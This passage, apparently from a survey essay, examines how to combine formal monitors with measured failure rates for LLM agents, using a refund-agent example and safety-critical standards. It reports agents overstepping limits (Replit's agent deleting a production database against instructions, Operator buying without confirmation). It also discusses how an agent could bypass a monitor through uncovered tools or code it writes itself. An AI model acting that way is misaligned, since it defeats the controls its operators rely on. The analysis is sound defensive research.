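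Kamath and colleagues also report that leading language models can translate English into Agent-C's rule language. This makes rules easier to write, but someone still has to notice when a word like "existing" is left out.

Still, a 5% error rate is much less serious in writing rules than in handling customers. If a language model gets one of 20 rules wrong, reviewers have to find that mistake once, and the corrected rule then applies to every conversation. An agent that mishandles 5% of conversations keeps making new mistakes. For a short list of important rules, translation errors therefore justify careful review but are a weak reason to give up on proofs.

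### Deciding when a fact is true

Even a perfectly translated rule depends on how the software decides that a customer is "verified". In τ-bench, an email address, or a name and postcode, is enough. Anna's neighbour probably knows all three. The proof shows that the agent refunds only people who supply matching details, but those people may not be the real customers.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations come from impostors, and the identity check wrongly accepts 5% of them. If each impostor asks for a refund, the shop pays about five of them a month without the agent ever breaking the refund rule. Sending a one-time code to the phone number on Anna's account would probably lower that number, but an impostor could have her phone. The shop has to measure how often the check is wrong, even if it can prove that the agent always waits for the check.

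Other facts are matters of judgement. Barke and Murali give the example of a cooking agent that must recognise rotten food. Developers can ask a language model to judge each time, or have it write a program that makes the judgement. The program always gives the same answer for the same data, but it can be consistently wrong.

The shop might have a rule that customers can keep an item that arrived damaged and still get a refund. A language model judges from a photograph whether the item is damaged. A monitor can enforce this rule without exception, but in the photograph a scratch that was there on arrival looks the same as one the customer made. A mistake also becomes more likely when a decision depends on several such judgements. If each of ten judgements is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90% of the time.

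### Harm, honesty and what the customer meant

Rules are easiest to specify when they concern things that software already records. Barke and Murali found several kinds of these rules in existing work: an agent may delete only what it owns, must stay within its budget, and may use a confirmation only once. They doubt that every social harm can be defined formally. For example, which images count as graphic depends on culture.

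Honesty is also difficult to write as a rule, because an agent can mislead a customer with statements that are all true. A program can check a promised delivery date against the order system, but whether true statements mislead depends on what the customer already believes and needs to know. Similarly, "cancel my last order" might mean the most recent order or the only one left, and no database records which the customer meant.

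Engineers usually replace such a requirement with a narrower one that software can check. The examples below show what the shop might use.

| What the shop wants | A rule software can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent out of private files | The agent opens files only in the "orders" folder | Someone saves a private file in that folder |
| Limit losses | Refunds total at most 2,000 dollars a day | The agent pays small refunds that nobody is owed |
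| Do what the customer meant | The customer confirms the order number before a cancellation | The customer clicks "yes" without reading |
| Be honest | Every delivery date matches the order system | The agent doesn't mention a known delay |
| Avoid harm | A manager approves every refund above 200 dollars | The agent gives dangerous advice about a product |

Each rule in the middle column is worth having, and a proof of it can be complete. Describing the result in the terms of the left-hand column is a mistake, because "the agent never harms customers" is a much larger claim than "a manager approves every refund above 200 dollars".

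Even the simpler rules need care. A limit of 200 dollars per refund doesn't stop the agent from issuing ten refunds of 190 dollars, so the shop has to decide whether the limit applies per refund, per customer or per day. Software can then check the limit by adding up the amounts. Most open-ended work can't be checked by a similar calculation. If the shop asks an agent to write a fair reply to an angry customer, people may disagree about whether the reply is fair even after reading all of it.

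### The systems around the agent

The double refund came from assuming that a failed call moves no money. An engineer can remove this assumption by letting every payment in the model succeed, fail, or succeed without a confirmation. The model checker then finds the double refund as a counterexample. One repair is to give each refund a unique reference number and have the payment service ignore any number it has already processed. The proof then depends on the payment service ignoring those repeats.

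Engineers can't remove every assumption this way. If the model allows the payment service to send money without a request, no rule about the agent's calls can prevent an unverified refund. Some researchers propose modelling far more of the world, but any proof about the shop still has to assume something about the systems the shop doesn't control.

Those systems also change. Suppose the agent writes amounts in cents, and a new version of the payment service reads them as dollars. A refund of 150 dollars, written as 15,000, becomes a refund of 15,000 dollars. The monitor still reads the amount as cents, so it registers a refund of 150 dollars, which is within the 200-dollar limit. The proof doesn't cover this error because it applies only to the old version of the service.

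The agent may also change. Barke and Murali note that some agents revise their memory, plans, instructions or code as they work. If the shop's agent can write and run its own programs, it may create a route to the payment service that wasn't in the model. The claim that the agent can't reach a system depends on passwords, permissions and network settings, which the shop has to test separately.

A better link between the formal model and the code can help. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study in which a language model writes a program, a formal model of it, and a mapping between their parts that a person can inspect. It was the only study in their review to produce such a mapping. A reviewer could use one to notice that the formal model leaves out a refund function, but not to learn how another company's payment service behaves when a connection fails.

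A monitor can stop the agent when a tool returns a response that the model of the world rules out, but a lost confirmation looks just like an ordinary failure. The shop therefore needs records from outside the agent, and would find the double refund by comparing its own list of refunds with the bank statement.

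## Why do reviews of agent reliability leave formal verification aside?

Comparing the shop's refunds with its bank statement measures what happened last month, regardless of what anyone had proved beforehand. Researchers who study agent reliability in general work mostly with evidence of this kind, such as repeated test runs, incident reports and logs, and write little about proof.

Reviewers may have considered formal verification and rejected it, or they may simply have been writing about something else. Three works from 2026 treat it differently. Rabanser and colleagues measure behaviour and list verification among open research questions. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sort 262 papers on testing and checking agents, and treat some kinds of formal verification as background. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt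 reliability engineering methods to AI without mentioning formal verification. None of them argues that formal verification has no place in reliability engineering.

### Twelve ways to measure an agent

Rabanser and colleagues begin by objecting that benchmarks usually report only the share of tasks an agent completes. Two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks can be very different to work with. If one always completes the same 60%, a shop can give the rest to its staff. If the other has a 60% chance of completing each task, the shop can't predict which customers' tasks will fail.

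To capture such differences, they looked at how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and process control. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
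| Consistency | Action mix | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether repeated runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost and time of a task are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change, relative to normal accuracy |
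| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks the agent rates at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close the stated confidence comes to the actual result, task by task |
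| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are in the tasks that contain one |

Outcome consistency is the simplest to work through. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score:

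1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

With five runs of a task, three successes give a score of 0.04, four give 0.36 and five give 1. A single failure therefore lowers the score by almost two-thirds. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The agent's final score is the average over all tasks. Because five runs leave a lot to chance, an agent with an even chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, since four or all five runs of some tasks would have the same result by luck. An earlier preprint made a mistake in calculating the score, so its scores may not be comparable with the current ones.

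The metric for action order shows how little consistency has to do with obeying a rule. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run into another, divides by the length of the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order, verifies the customer and issues the refund. A second run swaps the first two steps. Two of the three steps have to change, so the pair scores 1/3, although both runs obey the refund rule. A third run swaps the last two steps of the original. It also scores 1/3 against the original, but it breaks the rule because the agent issues the refund before verifying the customer.

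The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide a rare disaster, and say they treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The shop would need separate compliance and severity figures to tell the two agents apart.

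### What they found

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Kamath and colleagues and Sah and colleagues both used all 50 airline tasks in the tests described earlier, so some of the failures they counted may have come from errors in the benchmark.

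Every model attempted every task five times, with temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tool calls fail with 20% probability, changed the data format, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. GPT-4o then checked the run records for violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over two years of new models, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and renamed fields well, but several did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.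 Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

The newest models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, and severe violations were rare. But the severity figures somewhat understate how serious the violations were. The instructions to GPT-4o describe exposing personal data as "high" severity, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, while the researchers count everything above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. They acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises reliability concerns, and they list safety metrics that don't need such a judge as future work. A monitor that checks recorded runs would be such a metric for a rule like the refund rule.

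### Why they don't report a classical failure rate

In response to reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where this work appeared, Rabanser and colleagues considered a title that stressed measuring reliability over defining it. They kept the original because other researchers had already cited the preprint, and explained their position in an appendix instead.

According to these reviews, agents lack three things that a classical reliability figure requires. The first is an agreed definition of failure, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but violates an unspoken requirement. The second is a fixed operational profile, because an agent can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. The third is a specification of the operating conditions, which shift as the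 surrounding software, the data and the users change.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their metrics as a working substitute that researchers can calculate today. They argue that researchers should eventually define operating conditions, failures and exposure for agents as carefully as safety standards do. They also point out that software engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before developing mathematical models of how reliability grows. The heading of this passage puts measurement before formalization, but they conclude that the two must proceed in parallel. They say they differ from a purely formal position "on sequencing, but, critically, not in direction".

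"Formalization" here mainly means agreeing on what counts as a failure, under what conditions, and over how much use. The passage explains the decision not to report a probability of failure-free operation. It doesn't give a reason for leaving out formal verification. Agreed definitions of failure and of operating conditions would also make proofs easier, since they correspond to the specification and to the assumptions of the model.

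Their research agenda includes formal verification. They ask whether a runtime monitor should be another agent, a set of rules or a mixture. An agent monitor has the same weaknesses as the agent it supervises, whereas rule-based monitors "offer formal guarantees but limited coverage of novel failure modes". They also ask how to specify what an agent should do. Natural language is ambiguous, and formal specifications are hard to write for open-ended tasks, so they suggest combining the two, for example by pairing a natural-language instruction to do what the user wants with a formal rule against deleting files outside the working directory.

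Some researchers evidently consider verification part of "the science of agentic reliability", since they list questions about "partial verification" under that heading. They ask whether wrapping a larger agent in small components that engineers can verify could provide meaningful guarantees, even if nobody can verify the agent itself. They also ask which properties such a wrapper can check, how much overhead is acceptable, and what should happen when it rejects the agent's output. Work described earlier answers some of this. Ferrando gives conditions under which a monitor can guarantee a safety property, and Agent-C has the model try again after a rejection, though nobody has quantified how much overhead this adds.

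### 262 papers and no category for proof

Mirto and colleagues carried out a mapping study, which sorts and counts the literature on a topic without judging the quality of each paper. They searched five databases for work published between January 2019 and March 2026 and found 4,767 unique records. From these and a few papers found by other routes, they selected 262.

They say that model checking of finite-state software and formal verification of hybrid systems, which combine software with a physical process, serve as background. Their inclusion rules still allow formal methods if a paper gives enough technical detail and deals with a system that acts over several steps, so the 262 papers could have included a proof about an agent's workflow.

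Nobody could tell from the results, however, because the study has no category for it. Mirto and colleagues sort evidence into six families:

- benchmarks
- runtime monitors
- tests of software together with the physical process it controls
- assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable
- checks for changes in performance after deployment
- analysis of regulations

A paper can belong to several families. Benchmarks account for 183 of the 318 labels and runtime monitors for 58. Fifteen papers fit no family, and Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme doesn't count evidence such as formal verification of agent protocols. We can't work out the number of proofs from these fifteen, because a paper that proves something about a monitor would carry the runtime-monitor label, and some of the fifteen may have nothing to do with proof. The main search paired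 "verification" and similar words with terms such as "trajectory", "tool use" and "memory", so it may have missed papers that use terms like "states" and "transitions" instead. The study therefore can't show that proofs are rare in research on agents.

They do give a reason for caution about older verification methods when discussing systems with several agents. They consider those methods relevant but "only partially transferable", because language-model agents work with open-ended language and learned behaviour, whereas the older agents were bounded programs with finite vocabularies. More generally, they point out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context, that nobody can list every acceptable way to carry out an open-ended task, and that a tool's meaning can change without warning. Even so, they name formal verification as a candidate method for showing that agents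 which behave well separately also behave well together. They also say that their framework doesn't replace a simple, already verified backup controller that takes over from a more complex one.

One of the cases they constructed to illustrate the framework contains a rule much like the refund rule. Agents helping to set up an industrial motor drive must check the version of the machine's data before recommending any change to its settings. An agent handles the same fault twice and once makes its recommendation before the check. Mirto and colleagues would catch this by replaying the fault and comparing the order of the steps, but replays can miss a rare bad ordering. Ordinary code that withholds the recommendation until the check is done would prevent every such ordering, and a two-state model would be enough to prove it.

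### A reliability programme that doesn't mention proof

According to Pan and colleagues, a claim that an AI system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence. By evidence they mean tests before deployment, and monitoring and analysis of incidents afterwards. They show how to adapt established methods to AI, including systematic lists of the ways a system can fail, tests under deliberately harsh conditions, and statistical models of repeated failures. They discuss neither model checking nor theorem proving and don't say why, so any explanation is guesswork.

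Still, the controls they recommend for agents would be familiar to anyone who builds formal monitors. Every tool call, credential request and outgoing message should pass through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter, where fixed rules can block clearly forbidden actions. They advise engineers to describe the agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, and to restrict its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". A checkpoint that no action can bypass is also the main condition in Ferrando's proof.

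Pan and colleagues would judge the checkpoint by the number of dangerous actions it missed, its false alarms and the time it took to contain a problem. These measures are sensible, particularly for rules that involve judgement. For a fixed rule about recorded events, an engineer could also try to prove that no forbidden action gets through, as long as the conditions hold.

Much of their paper is about how hard it is to estimate failure rates at all. They illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019, counting disengagements, which are the times a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 disengagements over about 2.7 million miles, and Zoox reported 58 over fewer than 100,000 miles. Zoox's rate per mile was therefore about seven times as high, although Waymo's total was about four times as large.

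Under a standard model, Waymo's rate appears to have fallen slightly over the two years. But its monthly counts varied more than that model allows, and after Pan and colleagues corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. For agents, the equivalent of mileage might be tool calls or hours of work, but the literature still lacks records from real use that link failures to such measures. Pan and colleagues therefore refuse to calculate failure rates from reports of agent incidents.

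### Missing definitions

Two difficulties stated in the reviews might help explain why they leave out formal proof. One is that basic definitions are missing for agents, although Rabanser and colleagues use this only to explain why they don't report a classical failure rate. The other is that formal rules suit open-ended tasks poorly. Three more explanations are plausible, although no author states them: reliability researchers may want information that a proof can't provide, they may think that proofs don't scale, or they may belong to a different research community from verification researchers.

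Missing definitions cause at least as much trouble for a failure rate as for a proof. The agent described earlier gives in one time in ten when a customer claims a colleague has already checked their identity, and never fails otherwise. If nobody knows what share of customers will say this, its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 10%. A proof about a gate in front of the refund tool doesn't depend on that share, because it holds whatever customers say.

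The proof and the failure rate both depend on operating conditions. The shop can inspect most of the conditions behind the proof, such as which tools exist and whether every refund passes through the gate. The failure rate also depends on the language model, the prompt and customers' habits, so Pan and colleagues want engineers to repeat the affected tests whenever the model or prompt changes.

The shop can forbid one thing without first settling everything that counts as a failure. Measurement doesn't require a complete definition of failure either. A disengagement is a narrow event, quite different from a crash, and counting it was useful because everyone knew what it was. In their own experiments, Rabanser and colleagues wrote short lists of rules for their judge to apply, and τ-bench decides whether a task succeeded by comparing the final database with the expected one. The missing definitions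 didn't stop them from measuring, and wouldn't stop anyone from proving something about the same rules.

The paper opens with three incidents. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The first two broke rules of the same form as the refund rule, since one agent deleted data before approval and the other made a purchase before confirmation. An engineer could enforce either rule with a gate, provided that every route to the database or the payment goes through it.

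Rabanser and colleagues conclude that their metrics could have revealed all three weaknesses before release. That is plausible for frequent mistakes. A gate works equally well for rare ones, but tests can miss them. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one conversation out of 1,000. Running the 26 τ-bench tasks five times produces 130 conversations, and if these are independent, there is an 88% chance that none of them contains the mistake.

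### Rules for open-ended tasks

No gate would have stopped the New York chatbot, because whether business advice is legal depends on the law, the facts and the wording of the answer. Rabanser and colleagues are right that formal specifications are hard to write in cases like this, and Mirto and colleagues are right that the same is true of goals such as "escalate appropriately".

The objection is much weaker for actions. The shop's customers can type anything, but the agent can move money only through a short list of tools with named arguments, which is a finite vocabulary for this purpose. Even the most common violation on τ-bench is partly arithmetic. One of the three examples of wrong amounts in the judge's instructions is a refund that exceeds what the customer paid, which software can detect by comparing two numbers. Verification is more limited when agents coordinate through free text,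 because a proof about who sends messages to whom doesn't cover their content.

A harder problem is that a rule covers only what somebody thought of. A monitor that watches only the refund tool misses payments made through the order-editing tool, whereas a judge that reads the whole conversation might notice them. This limit is the best reason any of these authors give for not relying on formal rules alone. It supports testing agents alongside any proof, but doesn't count against enforcing the rules somebody did think of.

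### A different question

Rabanser and colleagues probably included no proofs in their experiments because they wanted to know other things. The shop couldn't learn from a proof of the refund rule whether its agent gives two customers the same answer, has steady costs, or can detect its own errors. So far, running the agent is the only practical way to measure most of the ten metrics outside safety. Robustness verification might one day cover reworded prompts, but researchers would first have to define "the same request" in numbers, the problem described earlier.

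Safety is different, and two of the three groups treat it that way. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their average. Mirto and colleagues make the distinction explicit in a motor-drive example, where 2 of an agent's 25 recommendations are unsafe. That rate is 8%, but with so few cases the plausible range is about 2% to 25%. Even this range assumes that the recommendations are independent, which is unlikely within one session. Mirto and colleagues therefore use the rate only to watch for trends and decide when to test the system again. They want the system to immediately block any action that violates a hard constraint, whatever the rate.

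This division seems right, but once someone has decided that an action must never happen, it matters whether the block can fail, and a count of past successes is only weak evidence about that. The wish to measure other things therefore explains why most of the metrics involve no proof, but not why proof should be left out when assessing hard constraints.

### Scale

None of the three works cites the size of language models as a reason for leaving out formal verification. Rabanser and colleagues perhaps hint at it when they hope for guarantees that don't require the agent itself to be verifiable. If they did mean size, their concern was reasonable for the neural network, since the certification work described earlier got no further than GPT-2.

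Although scale is a good reason not to try to verify GPT-5.5, it doesn't justify leaving a simple gate unverified. The refund tool's gate, for example, has two states whichever language model is behind it.

### Two research communities

Pan and colleagues cite journals of quality engineering and reliability and recent papers about AI. They cite none of the model checkers, theorem provers or formal monitors for agents described in earlier sections. People tend to use the methods of their own field, and this may fully explain the omission.

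The fields of agent reliability and formal verification are far from completely separate. In the reliability literature, Mirto and colleagues cite work on verifying multi-agent systems, and Rabanser and colleagues mention temporal logic. On the verification side, Dantas and colleagues reviewed formal methods and judged enforcement by a success rate. Researchers in both fields test agents on the same simulated airline.

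This kind of habit may explain why reviews leave out proofs, but it isn't a good reason to do so. It also leaves useful experiments undone. For example, someone could repeat Rabanser and colleagues' five runs of an agent with and without a formal monitor. The results would show whether blocked calls and retries make the agent's answers less consistent or its costs harder to predict. A proof that the monitor works wouldn't show either.

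Rabanser and colleagues take their four dimensions of reliability from practice in aircraft, reactors and railways. Some standards in these older engineering fields require low failure rates and also allow formal proof, so engineers there never had to choose between the two.

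## How does safety-critical engineering combine proofs with failure rates?

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft use failure rates for some problems and proofs or reviews for others, depending largely on the problem's source. When a relay wears out, engineers call it a random hardware failure, because identical relays wear out at different times. They can count such failures across thousands of relays, calculate a rate and install a spare. A design fault is a mistake in the plans or the code. Every copy contains it from the first day, so a spare fails in the same situation as the original.

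If a disk fails on the shop's server, a second server can take over. But the second server runs the same order-editing tool, so if that tool lets the agent pay refunds without a check, the fault remains after the switch.

Design faults also cause failures at some rate, because customers trigger them at irregular times. But engineers can remove a design fault for good once they find it, which they can't do with wear. Proof and review aim to find design faults or show that none are left. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) leaves hardware failures out of its calculations because they are better understood than design faults and contribute little by comparison.

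A language model's mistakes have more in common with design faults, since every copy of the model has the same weights. But nobody can find a faulty line of code and correct it, so developers mostly have to measure how often the mistakes happen.

### Where the standards put formal methods

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The table gives the target failure rates for a safety function in continuous use, and the 2010 edition's advice on formal methods and formal proof for software.

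| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Formal methods and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No recommendation |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Recommended |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Recommended |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Highly recommended |

Engineers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within the target rate. For software, they mainly have to show that they used suitable techniques, and proof is one of many. Proof isn't compulsory even at level 4, but a team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision.

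DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. It warns that meeting the objectives for a given level doesn't give the software a failure rate. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The analysis has to be sound, and developers have to justify its assumptions. They still have to test the software on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a proof about code doesn't show that the code works on that machine.

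The aircraft as a whole has a numerical target, and Littlewood and Rushby repeat a standard explanation for it. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. For none of them to be likely during the fleet's lifetime, each must occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

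ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. These properties describe how a network responds to changes in its input, so a developer who follows the standard still doesn't know how often the complete system will fail. None of these three documents was written for language-model agents.

### What tests alone can show

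An agent with failure probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent test runs without a failure. If it does so, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. One failure in the n runs would raise it to about 4.7/n.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. If none contained a violation and all were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 2.3%. But the five runs of each task have the same customer, order and policy. If the result never varied between runs of the same task, the test would contain only 26 independent observations, and the bound would be about 11%. The right figure lies between the two, provided the 26 tasks are a fair sample of real use.

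Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs. The shop would need three million clean conversations, or two and a half years of its business, to show a failure probability of one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that the billion hours of the aircraft target would take about 115,000 years of testing. With 1,000 copies running at once, this would still take more than a century.

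Two papers from 1993 argue that no statistical method avoids this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but this also needs far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and assume that the versions fail independently. Nobody can check that assumption by experiment at such low rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

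Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and before the test every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible. The chance of another s hours without failure is then:

∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

For s = t this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. They also concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but doesn't raise confidence enough for the most demanding targets.

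The shop doesn't need a failure rate of one in a billion to sell cameras. It can also run thousands of simulated conversations at once, which wasn't possible for the control systems these authors had in mind. This removes much of the difficulty of testing for long enough, but the simulated conversations still have to match the operational profile. Three million of them may be no better than three thousand at revealing a rare fraud that nobody has thought of.

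Aircraft makers reach their targets by combining tests with other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first study the design closely enough to be confident that it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident, then n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Even if any fault has the failure rate that makes the forecast worst, the chance of getting through those 10n hours is about 96%, compared with 1 in 11 (9%) under the earlier formula. Almost all of the improvement comes from the engineers' 95% confidence, which a proof can help to justify, rather than from the tests.

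The maker can then extend the claim year by year. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and each year without a failure supports a claim about the next. This works only if the future resembles the past, so a company that replaces its language model every few months would keep losing the record it had built up.

### How a proof enters a probability

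Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to combine a failure rate for one component with confidence in the design of another. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where Littlewood helped assess the reliability of the protection system in the early 1990s. Either of two systems could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it had to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

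A component is "possibly perfect" if it may be free of any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The probability that it isn't perfect measures doubt about the design, not the share of demands on which the component fails.

The same reasoning applies to an agent with a monitor. Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden action in 2% of tasks, and there is a 1% chance that the formally verified monitor has a fault. A forbidden action gets through only if the agent proposes it and the monitor misses it. The bound takes four steps:

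1. If the monitor is perfect, nothing gets through. The probability of a breach is therefore at most the probability that the agent proposes a forbidden action and the monitor is imperfect.
2. A faulty monitor might still catch many forbidden actions. The calculation ignores this and assumes that it misses all of them.
3. Whether the monitor has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every task. Learning that it has one therefore doesn't change the chance that the agent misbehaves on the next task.
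4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so at most 0.02% of tasks end in a breach.

Step 3 would fail if the monitor were merely reliable, like a second language model that misses forbidden actions in 1% of all conversations. Suppose the agent gives in whenever a customer claims that a colleague has already checked them, which happens in 2% of conversations, and the second model makes all its mistakes in those same conversations. Both then fail in 1% of conversations, fifty times the 0.02% you get by multiplying the two rates. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying such rates.

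The 0.02% figure is an average over two very different possibilities. The monitor has a 99% chance of being perfect, in which case 10,000 tasks produce no breach, and a 1% chance of being faulty, in which case they may produce about 200. An unmonitored agent that broke the rule independently in 0.02% of tasks would have the same expected number of breaches, two, but only about a 14% chance of completing all 10,000 tasks without one.

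The bound also holds up better than a test result when someone attacks the agent. If fraudsters learn a sentence that always works on the language model, the 2% becomes 100%, and the probability of a breach rises to at most 1%. The calculation already assumes that a faulty monitor never catches anything, so a fraudster who knows the fault can't raise the probability above 1%.

### Where the one per cent comes from

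The 1% is an assessor's judgement, not the result of a proof. The assessor has to consider everything that could be wrong with the monitor, including the rule itself, the proof tool, and any route to a payment that the monitor doesn't cover. Littlewood and Rushby don't assume that a component with a valid proof is perfect, because the proof may start from a flawed specification. They suggest values between 1% and 0.01% are credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

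*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* proposes using the record of similar earlier systems, but that record must be long. By the 3/n rule, 50 earlier monitors with no faults would support an upper bound of only about 6% on the chance that a new one is faulty, and the shop would need about 300 to reach 1%. Few developers have built 300 comparable monitors and run each long enough to know that it had no faults.

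The assessor's doubts about the agent and the monitor may also be connected. If tests show that the agent misunderstands the refund policy, the assessor might suspect that whoever wrote the monitor's rule misunderstood it too. The independence in step 3 doesn't solve this problem, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Littlewood and Rushby describe one remedy, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the agent's rate is below 2%, and 90% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is below 1%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 0.02%.

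If the agent and the monitor both read from the same customer database, one wrong entry can mislead both. Littlewood and Rushby add the rate of failures caused by such shared parts to the product. If shared data leads to a forbidden refund in 0.1% of tasks, the total is 0.1% + 0.02%, or 0.12%. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be faulty would lower this only to 0.102%, so the shop should spend its money on the database.

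### When a perfect monitor watches the wrong thing

The calculation covers only breaches of the monitored rule. The 0.02% does not include the risk that the agent gives a customer dangerous advice about a battery.

Even when a rule covers the right subject, it may not accurately capture the danger it should prevent. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor had reset one of the aircraft's data connections because readings showed the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, which the monitor's designers considered implausible. The readings were correct. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

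In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks still held plenty. A fault had kept the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. An independent component detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They advise engineers to derive a monitor's rules from the argument that the whole system is safe, because components often meet their own requirements while the system fails.

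A rule matches the danger better in some cases than in others, so Littlewood and Rushby measure the match as a failure rate. The error rate of the shop's identity check is one such rate.

A monitor can also do harm by blocking something it should allow, as on Flight 903. Nothing else in the system corrects such a mistake, so the agent's good behaviour doesn't reduce the risk. A modest claim about the monitor is enough if a false alarm only turns on a warning light, but engineers need much stronger evidence or a different design if it can blank the pilots' instruments.

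### Weighting robustness proofs by use

Robustness proofs, which cover a whole region of a network's inputs, can enter a failure rate more directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often the network errs within each cell and how often real inputs fall into it. The overall rate of misclassification is then:

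Σ (share of real inputs in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong)

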